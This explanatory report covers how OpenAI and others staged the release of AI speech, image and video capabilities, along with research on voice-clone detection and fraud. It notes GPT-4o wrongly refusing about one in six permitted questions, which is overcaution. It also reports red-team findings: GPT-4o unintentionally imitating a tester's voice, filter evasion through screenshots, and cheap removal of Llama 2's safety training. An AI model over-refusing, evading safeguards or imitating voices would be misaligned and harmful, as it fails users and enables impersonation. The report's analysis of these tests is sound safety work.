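# Staged and trusted-partner release of AI audio and video capabilities

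## What does it mean to release an AI capability in stages?

Staged release means releasing an AI model, or one of its features, to increasingly large groups of users or in increasingly capable versions. AI developers have relied on it heavily for speech and video. Typically, a company demonstrates a new capability publicly, gives access first to testers or selected firms, and opens it to everyone later, if at all.

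OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The model takes in text, sound, images and video and produces text, sound and images, but according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the company was releasing only text and image input and text output that day. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid tier, would get a test version of the new voice mode "in the coming weeks". Audio and video would also come to the API, which lets outside software use the model, but only for "a small group of trusted partners".

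Announcing, previewing and releasing a capability are different acts. An announcement tells the public that the capability exists, and outsiders can watch demonstrations but not use it. A limited preview lets selected people or organisations use the announced capability. A full release, or general availability, lets any customer in a supported country use it. On 13 May, OpenAI began releasing GPT-4o's text and image features, while most of the public could hear its audio only in the videos on the announcement page.

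ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had chained three models, one to transcribe speech, one to compose a reply and one to read it out. GPT-4o handled everything in a single neural network, so OpenAI was releasing some of that model's inputs and outputs and holding back others, not finishing a separate audio product. It attributed the wait to technical infrastructure, usability and safety. Only the last concerns risk, and the announcement doesn't make clear how much each reason mattered.

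### The steps of access

A capability can pass through six steps on its way to the public. Developers skip some steps and run others at the same time, and many commercial models never reach the sixth.

A staged release starts with internal use. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, its staff were already using the model for support, sales, content moderation and programming, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑4*. At this stage the developer can see every request, restrict the model to any purpose and switch it off without affecting customers. But nobody outside the company can check the developer's judgement.

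Red teamers are testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, before or during its release. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it counted more than 70 outside experts in this role. OpenAI's later *GPT‑4o System Card*, a published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards, puts the number at more than 100. Those testers spoke 45 languages between them and worked on successive snapshots of the model. The developer can still record everything the testers do and close their access when the exercise ends. Because red teamers deliberately look for faults, the developer cannot learn from them how often ordinary people will run into those faults.

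A trusted partner is an organisation that the developer picks for early access under agreed conditions. The contract can require the partner to report on its work, which tells the developer more about how the model is used, and can limit the model to named purposes. The developer can withdraw access by ending the agreement. If the partner has its own customers, though, the developer can see what they do only through the partner's product.

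When a developer opens access through a waitlist or a paid tier, it can still watch traffic and suspend accounts, but it no longer knows each user. OpenAI opened GPT-4's text API through a waitlist in 2023, with default limits of 200 requests and 40,000 tokens (fragments of words) a minute. A waitlist also lets the developer ration computing power. OpenAI said it would add developers gradually "to balance capacity with demand".

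When a capability becomes generally available, the developer stops selecting who can use it but keeps its other controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls a developer has while it hosts a model: monitoring usage, imposing rate limits, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The developer can also add a provenance signal to the model's output, which is a watermark or attached record showing that AI made the recording or video.

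When a developer releases open weights, it publishes the numerical parameters that make up a trained model for download and loses all of these powers over each copy. It may still attach a licence, but it cannot see who breaks it. A determined user can also undo the model's safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. From internal use to general availability, the developer gives up control gradually and can take some of it back, but it cannot reverse the publication of weights.

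### What a developer can stage

The six steps describe the audience, and that is only one of five things that a developer can open gradually.

A developer can also limit which features it releases at first. OpenAI said that GPT-4o's audio would launch with preset voices only. A preset voice is a synthetic voice that the developer supplies, usually based on recordings of a hired actor. A custom voice is one that a customer makes from a recording of a particular speaker or from a written description. The difference matters because a custom voice can reproduce a real person's recognisable voice. OpenAI had made the same distinction the year before. According to its *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), its speech technology could build a realistic voice from a few seconds of sample speech. ChatGPT users could choose from five voices made with actors, while Spotify, as a partner, piloted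 the translation of podcasts in the podcasters' own voices.

Developers can also release a small, weaker version of a model before a large one, or release a model country by country, often for legal reasons. When OpenAI was deciding in 2023 whether its software should analyse faces, it considered that Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people’s faces*. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) illustrates a drawback of restricting access by region. Cutting off access in a region at war can stop people generating disinformation, but it also stops everyone else there from using the system.

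An AI developer can also release a capability in one product before another. In its own app, it designs the interface, writes the rules and deals with users directly, whereas users of an API-based product reach the model through another company's software. According to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*, OpenAI announced GPT-4's image input for ChatGPT on 25 September 2023 and for the API on 6 November. "Available" can therefore mean very little by itself, because a feature may be open to all of an app's subscribers in one country but not to any outside software developers.

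### GPT-2 and the origin of the practice

Staged release became a recognised practice in AI in 2019 with OpenAI's text model GPT-2. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. So the company published the model's four sizes one at a time over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the sequence and the work between stages.

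| 2019 | Size of model released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The first blog post and paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

Four universities and institutes studied the withheld models between releases. Partners could use a model only for approved internal research, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit manuscripts for safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

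Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real New York Times article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger models around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the real article. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This suggested that the last release, of the largest model, would add fairly little to what a propagandist could already download.

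A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing and found that it soon produced text consistent with each ideology, so misuse was possible in principle. Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse and found discussion of it but almost no attempts. Solaiman and colleagues caution that monitoring forums can detect amateurs but not states or skilled criminal groups, which would not plan their work there.

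Critics objected to the delay for two reasons. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, built a similar model and published it, partly to show that outsiders could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, also replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking with researchers. OpenAI conceded that it could not rely on secrecy after describing the method and releasing the smaller models. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a fake-news generator called Grover, argued that defenders need large generators. They favoured releasing such models because their largest one recognised text from the Grover family with 92% accuracy.

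OpenAI's own tests support only part of that argument. Its best detector identified the largest GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy using RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, so defenders could detect the writing without having the generator itself. But detectors trained on the small models' output were less accurate on the large models' output, so defenders needed samples from the large models. OpenAI had published those samples in May, six months before it released the largest model. At least for detection, a developer could help defenders by publishing samples while withholding the weights.

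### A scale of openness and a theory of control

Every stage of GPT-2's release was a download, so OpenAI could delay a stage but not undo it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) also calls model size "a very imprecise method" of control, because a smaller model is worse at all tasks, including harmless ones. More generally, knowing how a system works is useful for both good and bad purposes, and no partial disclosure enables only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and got the full system.

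Shevlane proposes structured access, in which developers keep the model itself and offer its use through a service they control, so that they can limit, monitor and withdraw that use. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, either through software, such as an output filter, or through procedures, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy of the model without them. Both sets are much easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's servers than on the user's machine. An early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API from 2020. OpenAI permitted some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

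One objection to structured access is that it leaves power with the developer, which has a commercial interest in what it decides. Shevlane replies that open release would not share that power either, because it lets each person use the technology as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead. This is a fair answer to people who equate openness with democracy, but it depends on those outside bodies existing. Without them, the company decides alone, and Shevlane accepts that structured access gives it that power in practice.

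Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and had since moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, set out the options as a gradient with six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access, where people use the model through a web page or similar interface;
- access through the cloud or an API, which allows more research and still lets the developer track users;
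- downloadable, where users hold the model but may lack other parts, such as the training data;
- fully open, with every component public.

As a release becomes more open, outsiders can scrutinize the system more easily, but the developer has more difficulty controlling misuse. In the most closed releases, outsiders depend on examples the developer chooses to show, which may be the flattering ones. Developers can also select who gets access, which is called gating, whether they release the system through hosting, an API or a download. Gating works poorly for downloads because recipients can pass the files on.

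Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale, because the other five levels describe how much access people have to a system at a given time, while staging describes how that access changes. Solaiman classifies systems by how they were first released, so GPT-2 counts as "staged" even though anyone could download it by 2023. Developers can also lose control of the process. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked them 12 days later. There is also no agreed length for a stage. Solaiman says only that substantial research on social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

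### One modality, one partner: GPT-4's image input

OpenAI applied these ideas to a new modality, images, in 2023. On 14 March it released GPT-4's text capability but held back its ability to read images, which it would prepare for wider use with "a single partner". The partner was Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers. Users could join a waitlist in the app the same day, according to Be My Eyes' *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer)* (2023). Tech.eu's *Be My Eyes is collaborating with OpenAI’s GPT-4 to improve accessibility* (2023) reported that Be My Eyes planned to add testers over the following weeks and release the product later in the year.

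Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool from March to early August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023). By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers found that the model made basic mistakes and stated them with confidence; in one case, it described a menu item that did not exist. They also noticed better text recognition and fewer errors over time, though OpenAI gives no figures. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street.

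Describing faces caused the most trouble. Partway through the pilot, Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, found that the app had stopped doing it, Deccan Herald reported. OpenAI worried about privacy law and about what the model might say about a person's gender or emotional state. Many testers wanted the descriptions back. Be My Eyes called the omission "frustrating and disappointing" in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023) and stressed that its users were asking for descriptions of people, not their names. OpenAI could remove the descriptions mid-pilot only because it hosted the model.

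Access later widened beyond Be My Eyes. Some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had the image feature by the middle of the year, and one of them, the business professor Ethan Mollick, received it without notice. OpenAI also ran a three-month trial with more than a thousand testers, under a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases successive systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next safer. It examined samples of the trial's traffic from July and August for attempts to identify people, get medical advice or break CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The Be My Eyes release was unlikely to reveal much about misuse of that kind, because its users were blind people who wanted to know what was in front of them.

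On 25 September OpenAI announced image input for paying ChatGPT users, a little over six months after the first preview. By then it had trained the model to refuse to identify people from photographs, and it reported success in more than 98% of its internal tests. The model also refused to guess traits such as race, or anything else about a person that a picture cannot show, such as their job. A separate tool read any text in an uploaded image, to stop users from evading the filters by submitting a forbidden request as a screenshot.

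Red teamers supplied the examples that taught the model to refuse unfounded guesses. OpenAI credits Be My Eyes with the finding that users valued being able to discuss a picture that happened to include a person, such as someone on a television screen when the user was looking for the right button on the remote control. Refusing every image with a face would have been simpler but would have prevented that use. The testers' larger request had not been met at launch. OpenAI said that it was designing a way for the Be My Eyes app to describe people's faces without naming them, which would give the partner's users a feature that the general public did not have.

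## Why have speech and video been released more cautiously than text?

The Be My Eyes pilot tested a model that took pictures as input and produced text. Models that produce speech and video raise further problems, because people usually take a familiar voice as evidence that the person spoke, and a video as evidence that the event happened. Readers of an email know that anybody could have typed it, though text can still deceive them, and criminals impersonated people by letter and email long before AI.

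### Imitating a particular person

A voice-cloning system takes a recording of someone and generates new sentences in that person's voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs, using only two recordings of each speaker. A group of 304 listeners then heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic, so they were roughly in the position of someone answering the phone. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

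Another 300 listeners tried to pick out the artificial voices. They identified clones correctly 61% of the time and real voices 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used a harder comparison, with recordings of 100 public figures from different interviews and podcasts and 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners. In 59% of responses, listeners heard a clone and a real recording as the same person. This is lower than 83%, but listeners matched two real recordings of one person only 69% of the time, because people sound different from one occasion to the next. They matched recordings of two different people 26% of the time, so the clones were much closer to the real speaker than to a stranger.

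How well listeners can detect a cloned voice depends heavily on the voices and the set-up. In the last of three experiments in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 people labelled 72% of human voices as human, 70% of clones and 39% of generic synthetic voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the human recordings as well, which took away some possible clues. For *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) played the same human and cloned voices to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who first heard labelled examples and practised. These listeners did better than chance, but were no more accurate when they felt confident.

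Listeners did worse in two smaller experiments. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard openings of scam calls and classified only 37.5% correctly. The experiment used two generic AI voices and two human speakers, so the low score may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people tried to mark the synthetic parts of recordings, and they detected fully synthetic speech at rates below chance.

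Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports 60–80% accuracy in many earlier studies, but cites one in which people who knew a professor correctly recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. Training has had mixed results. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy.

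### Voice checks and recorded evidence

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. Typically, the software turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice, compares it with a list stored when the customer enrolled, and accepts the caller if the two are similar enough. A good clone reproduces the features that the software compares. Tang and Groh argue that a check trained only to recognise who is speaking would probably accept clones, including some that a human listener would hear as someone else. They tested eleven publicly available speech models, not a working bank system, which might also test for synthetic speech.

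Forensic examiners face the same difficulty. They estimate how much more strongly a recording supports the claim that a suspect spoke than the claim that someone else did. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) points out that this calculation doesn't test whether a human produced the speech, so a clone could strongly implicate an innocent person. Two practising examiners usually recognised speech from YourTTS, an older open-source system, but had more trouble with ElevenLabs. Criminals can also use cloning to hide their own voices. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that automatic speaker identification performs substantially worse on such recordings.

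Software can help detect fakes. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which 1,768 players tried to tell real speech from clips made by 138 speech systems. Players were right 69% of the time, and the researchers' detector was right 94.5% of the time. But detectors often do poorly on unfamiliar speech systems, and Barrington and colleagues note that most cannot yet work during a live call.

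Convincing fakes can also lead people to doubt genuine recordings. Müller and Choong compared their players with those of a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people increasingly distrust authentic audio. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.)

Lavan and colleagues' experiments suggest that Müller and Choong's players may have doubted real clips because the fakes in the game had improved, rather than because the players had become more suspicious in daily life. Lavan and colleagues' listeners labelled the same 40 human voices as human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. At least some of the game's real clips also came from newer collections.

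The evidence on video is older and more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did only slightly better than chance, and another in which they identified fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. Those studies predate today's video generators.

### Sexual imagery, guesses about speakers and attachment

With some image and video tools, a user can put a real person's face into a sexual scene. Unlike fraud, this does harm even if nobody is deceived. A watermark can show viewers that a video is fake, but it doesn't undo the humiliation, and the person shown never agreed to the developer's terms. It is hard to tell from official figures how common this is. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals typically threaten to publish sexual images, but not how many of the images were made with AI. It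 also counts 1,764 AI-related complaints of extortion and 763 of harassment or stalking, but doesn't separate out the sexual cases.

A model that listens poses a different risk, because it may draw conclusions about the speaker. According to OpenAI, the language model in ChatGPT's earlier voice mode worked from a transcript, so it could not hear the user's tone, other people in the room or background noise, whereas GPT-4o could. Researchers have used speech to estimate stress, emotion, age, sex and personality, according to *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*. A model might identify a stranger from a recording, or make an unfounded guess about someone's ethnicity or health. As with descriptions of faces, refusing all questions about a speaker would also prevent helpful answers, such as telling a deaf user whether a caller sounds angry.

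Speaking with a machine may also lead people to become attached to it. GPT-4o could laugh and sing, and it answered speech in 0.32 seconds on average, about as quickly as a person, while ChatGPT's earlier voice mode took 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Lavan and colleagues warn that users may confide too much in a human-sounding machine, or trust it too much, because they attribute feelings to it.

Their own data offer only limited support. In one experiment, 50 listeners rated generic synthetic voices slightly more trustworthy than human ones (58 against 54 out of 100) and much more dominant (58 against 40). These ratings were first impressions of a single sentence, and attachment would presumably take many conversations to form.

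### Why moderation is harder

A developer can check a whole written reply before showing it, or remove it from the screen afterwards. In a live conversation, the user hears each word as the model speaks. Holding back the audio for one second to check it would roughly quadruple GPT-4o's average response time. If the developer checks the audio as it plays, it can cut the model off mid-sentence, but the user has already heard the beginning.

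A transcript leaves out tone and whose voice is speaking, so the simplest check, running an ordinary text filter on transcribed speech, can miss harmful uses. "See you at home tonight" can be friendly or threatening depending on the tone. "I've had an accident and need money" is an ordinary sentence, but it can be fraud when a cloned voice says it to the mother of the person being imitated. A filter also can't tell from a recording alone whether the person agreed to have their voice cloned, so the developer needs some other proof of consent.

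The meaning of a video can depend on the combination of picture and sound, so a filter that checks images and words separately might miss harmful content. For example, it might pass footage of a queue outside a bank and a calm voice saying that withdrawals have stopped, because each is harmless alone, but together they could start a panic. A filter that checks single frames can also miss an action that becomes clear only over several seconds.

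### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about a million complaints about online crime in 2025, with total losses of $20.9 billion. AI-related crime accounted for 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) and $893 million of the losses (about 4%). People aged 60 or over accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses.

These figures include scams that use AI-generated text, not just voice or video. IC3 adds the tracking label "AI Related" to complaints that already have another crime type. The largest category is investment scams, at $632 million. In these, criminals use AI both to write thousands of different conversations and to fake celebrity endorsements, and the FBI doesn't separate the two. Its $30 million figure for scams on businesses also combines generated emails with cloned voices. The category closest to pure voice cloning is the "distress"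 scam, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to these scams, less than 1% of the AI-related total.

The real sum could be higher, because victims may not realise that a voice was synthetic or may never report the crime. But some may blame AI when the impersonator was human. In Bhatti and colleagues' experiment, most listeners wrongly labelled five of the eight human recordings as AI. The figures also show no trend, because IC3 did not use the label in 2023 or 2024.

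So far, these statistics don't show that cloned voices cost victims more than AI-written messages do. Lack of access to voice cloning doesn't obviously explain this, since several companies were selling it by early 2024. The argument for special caution over speech depends more on the listening experiments, and on harms that don't appear as financial losses, than on recorded fraud.

### The New Hampshire robocall

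Election interference is one such harm. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged it.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, reconstructed the events from emails and interviews in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a magician, at 8:57 on the morning before the calls. The magician used ElevenLabs' software, sent back two versions at 10:13, and received $150. Kramer then had a calling company place 9,581 calls that displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The number of calls doesn't show how many voters stayed at home, and Biden won the primary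 as a write-in candidate.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying a false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids callers to display misleading numbers with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of what the message contains. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had agreed in August to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024). In February, the FCC had confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices.

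In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, although he admitted creating the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the state had held the primary in defiance of the national party and it was only a straw poll. He also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

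Five months later, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. Kramer had not appeared in court to contest the lawsuit. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The case shows that a convincing imitation took little time and money to make, and that the legal consequences were uncertain even after investigators had found the person responsible.

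### Reasons for delay other than misuse

A developer might hold back speech or video even if every user were honest, partly because both can require a lot of computing power. Five seconds of video at an ordinary frame rate contain more than a hundred images, and a live voice conversation uses computing power for as long as it continues. The developer may also need to make a speech system faster, because a pause of several seconds is tolerable in a text chat but awkward in conversation.

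The model may simply need more training before release. OpenAI planned to make GPT-4o's audio more usable through post-training, when a developer adjusts how a trained model behaves. A speech model has to learn, for example, to stop talking when the user interrupts and to ignore a television in the background.

The law can also delay a release. A video model may reproduce a film character, or a singing model may reproduce a copyrighted song, and the owners of such works may object to their use in training. Illinois's rules on biometric data, which OpenAI considered when deciding whether to let GPT-4 describe faces, also cover voiceprints. A company may therefore wait for licences or legal advice, or exclude certain countries from the release.

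Outsiders often can't tell which reason was decisive, partly because reasons like the three OpenAI gave for delaying GPT-4o can overlap. One round of post-training could teach the model both to handle interruptions and to refuse to imitate people. A safety filter needs computing power and slows the reply, so infrastructure work may partly be safety work.

Companies also have reasons to emphasise the explanations that make them look better. A company short of servers may cite caution, while one that has found an embarrassing flaw may cite infrastructure. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, but said it would not release it widely because of possible misuse, especially in an election year. It had applied to trademark the name ten days earlier, which suggested commercial plans, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI holds back public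 release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). The safety explanation could still be true, since a company can plan to sell a product and also worry about its misuse.

The form of a restriction can suggest the reason for it. Allowing only preset voices saves little computing power, so it suggests concern about impersonation or performers' rights. A limit on minutes per user more strongly suggests concern about cost, and a block on particular countries suggests legal concerns. But a developer may have several reasons for the same limit, and usually only its staff know which problem they solved last before release.

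### Which risks can a small pilot reveal?

A small pilot is good at finding frequent faults that cooperative users will notice and report, such as slow replies, misheard accents, filters that interrupt harmless conversations and wrong guesses about their age or mood. Some questions don't require a pilot. A developer can use a few hundred paid listeners to measure how closely its voice clones resemble real speakers, as Barrington and colleagues did, and red teamers can find out whether a safeguard can be evaded.

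Neither group reveals how often criminals will try to misuse a product. Voice Engine's first testers agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent and to disclose that the voices were AI-generated. Those conditions protect the public during the test, but they exclude the misuse that the developer most needs to learn about. Fraudsters and makers of sexual imagery will look for the product with the weakest safeguards, open new accounts when they lose old ones and share methods that work. Most of their victims do not use the product. A grandmother who receives a call in a fake version of her grandson's voice cannot tell which company's software produced it, so if she complains, she will go to the police or the FBI rather than the developer.

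Detecting other risks takes time or scale more than hostile users. Attachment to a model may develop over months in a small minority of people, so a short test with a few hundred users could miss it entirely. Distrust of genuine recordings depends on the fakes circulating from all developers' models, so no single company's pilot can measure it. Guesses about speakers belong partly to both groups of risks, since testers can discover that a model makes them but not how an employer or a call centre will use them.

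Voice-based identity checks are an exception among the fraud risks. Before releasing a cloning tool, a developer can, with a bank's permission, test it against the bank's system. The bank can then change the check while access to the tool is still limited.

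## How did OpenAI release its speech models?

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it to produce ChatGPT's voices. ChatGPT users had been hearing the model for six months when OpenAI announced it in March 2024 and declined to release it widely. The one feature the company held back was the ability to copy a new speaker's voice from a recording.

Both uses rely on the same process, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make when reading a given text. To generate speech, the model needs the new text, a 15-second speech sample and the sample's transcript. It uses a method called diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the audio closely matches how that speaker would say the text.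 OpenAI doesn't have to retrain the model for each speaker. A preset voice is therefore a clone of a hired actor's voice, and it differs from a custom voice mainly in who supplies the sample.

### Preset voices first

OpenAI first tested the model internally on public and private voice samples. In the summer of 2023, before ChatGPT could speak, OpenAI began showing the technology to senior policymakers from around the world and discussing the risks with them.

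OpenAI had started casting that May. It worked with actors, talent agencies, casting directors and industry advisers, and added the resulting voices to ChatGPT in September. It limited Voice Engine to that use because, it said, the model's capabilities presented new risks. In November it let outside developers use the model through a text-to-speech API. Actors had recorded 15-second samples for the API's six preset voices. Developers could have any text read in these voices but could not add others.

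This restriction made it much harder to impersonate a specific person, but other kinds of fraud were still possible. A criminal could use a preset voice to read out a false message from a bank, since few customers know what the bank's staff sound like.

### The cloning preview

Spotify's podcast translations were an early exception to OpenAI's rule of offering only preset voices. In late 2023 OpenAI began letting a few other organisations test voice cloning privately, and it announced the tests on 29 March 2024. About ten developers had access by then. OpenAI had earlier planned to admit up to 100 but reduced the number.

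OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) names five of the organisations and describes their work:

- Age of Learning, an education company, generated scripted voice-overs and, with GPT-4, spoken replies to individual pupils.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated videos into other languages in the speaker's own voice. A French speaker's clone kept its French accent in English.
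- Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers, gave them spoken feedback in languages including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.
- Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities, offered non-verbal users distinctive voices that stayed the same from one language to another.
- The Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the Lifespan health system in Rhode Island, piloted the tool with patients whose speech was impaired. Doctors recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project.

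Only some of these projects depended on copying a particular person's voice. HeyGen's speakers and the hospital's patients wanted to sound like themselves. Age of Learning and Livox mainly needed more varied voices than OpenAI's presets offered, and Dimagi needed speech in its health workers' languages. A developer could have met much of that demand with more preset voices, without letting anyone upload a recording.

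Besides banning unauthorised impersonation and undisclosed AI voices, OpenAI required partners to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent. It also barred them from building tools that let individual users create their own voices. A single such tool could have given thousands of strangers access to voice cloning. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

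OpenAI said that any wide release should have two further safeguards: a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service, and a "no-go voice list" to detect and block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The list would protect only prominent people, so everyone else would depend on the consent check.

OpenAI said that after the tests and discussion with people outside the company, it would decide "whether and how" to release the tool. It did not promise a release once these safeguards existed. In the meantime, it asked society to prepare, for example by phasing out voice checks at banks. In June it described Voice Engine as "not widely available yet".

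### Why GPT-4o's voice was harder to restrict

Voice Engine takes the speaker's sample as a separate input, so OpenAI could prevent cloning by not letting customers supply a sample. This safeguard doesn't work for GPT-4o, announced in May 2024. The same neural network processes the user's speech and generates the spoken reply, so anyone who talks to it also gives it a sample of their voice.

Red teamers found that, in rare cases, GPT-4o began imitating the user's voice without anyone intending it. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's.

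During post-training, OpenAI used the approved actors' voices in the example answers so that the model learned to keep to them. It also built a classifier, a separate program that compares the output voice with the chosen preset voice while the model is speaking and stops the conversation if they don't match.

OpenAI reported in the GPT-4o system card that the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice in internal tests. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 25 was false in English and one in 20 in other languages. The test samples included other preset voices, human recordings and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt. The result suggests that the classifier is reliable against similar imitations, but it could still miss some in millions of real conversations.

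### What the other tests found

The red teaming lasted from early March to late June 2024, so it was still under way when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May. In the first of four phases, ten people tested an early version with single exchanges of speech or text. In the second, 30 people tried longer conversations with images and the first safeguards. In the third, 65 people tested improved safeguards and image output. In the fourth, 65 people spoke to the model in real time through ChatGPT's iPhone app and could also show it video. The phases add up to 170 testers, but OpenAI counts "more than 100", so some people presumably took part more than once.

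OpenAI turned the red teamers' discoveries into repeatable tests. It also used Voice Engine, an earlier model that it considered too risky to release widely, to convert existing written tests into speech for GPT-4o. This meant the company did not have to write a new set of tests, but equations and computer code are awkward to read aloud, and synthetic questions lack the background noise, interruptions and varied intonation of real conversations.

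Some of the tests concerned privacy. GPT-4o was supposed to refuse to identify speakers from their voices, but it was allowed to name the author of famous words. If someone recited "four score and seven years ago", for example, it could attribute the line to Abraham Lincoln. An early version correctly refused 83% of the time, and the released version 98%. The released version also answered 83% of the permitted questions, up from 70%, but still wrongly refused about one in six.

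GPT-4o did less well with questions about a speaker's characteristics. OpenAI wanted it to refuse to guess traits that a voice can't reveal, such as intelligence or religion, and to answer cautiously about traits that it might, such as accent. The early version did this correctly 60% of the time and the released version 84%. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why it considered 84% good enough for release.

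Two tests produced more encouraging results. The refusals GPT-4o had learned in text carried over almost completely to speech. It gave safe answers to 99% of the written prompts and 100% of the spoken ones. Its safety behaviour also didn't vary noticeably between 27 English-speaking voices from many countries. But OpenAI scored safety from transcripts, so these tests did not cover the tone of the answers.

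OpenAI had shown GPT-4o singing in May. For copyright reasons, it instructed the model not to sing during the first public test and built filters to block any output that contained music.

### The delay to GPT-4o's voice mode

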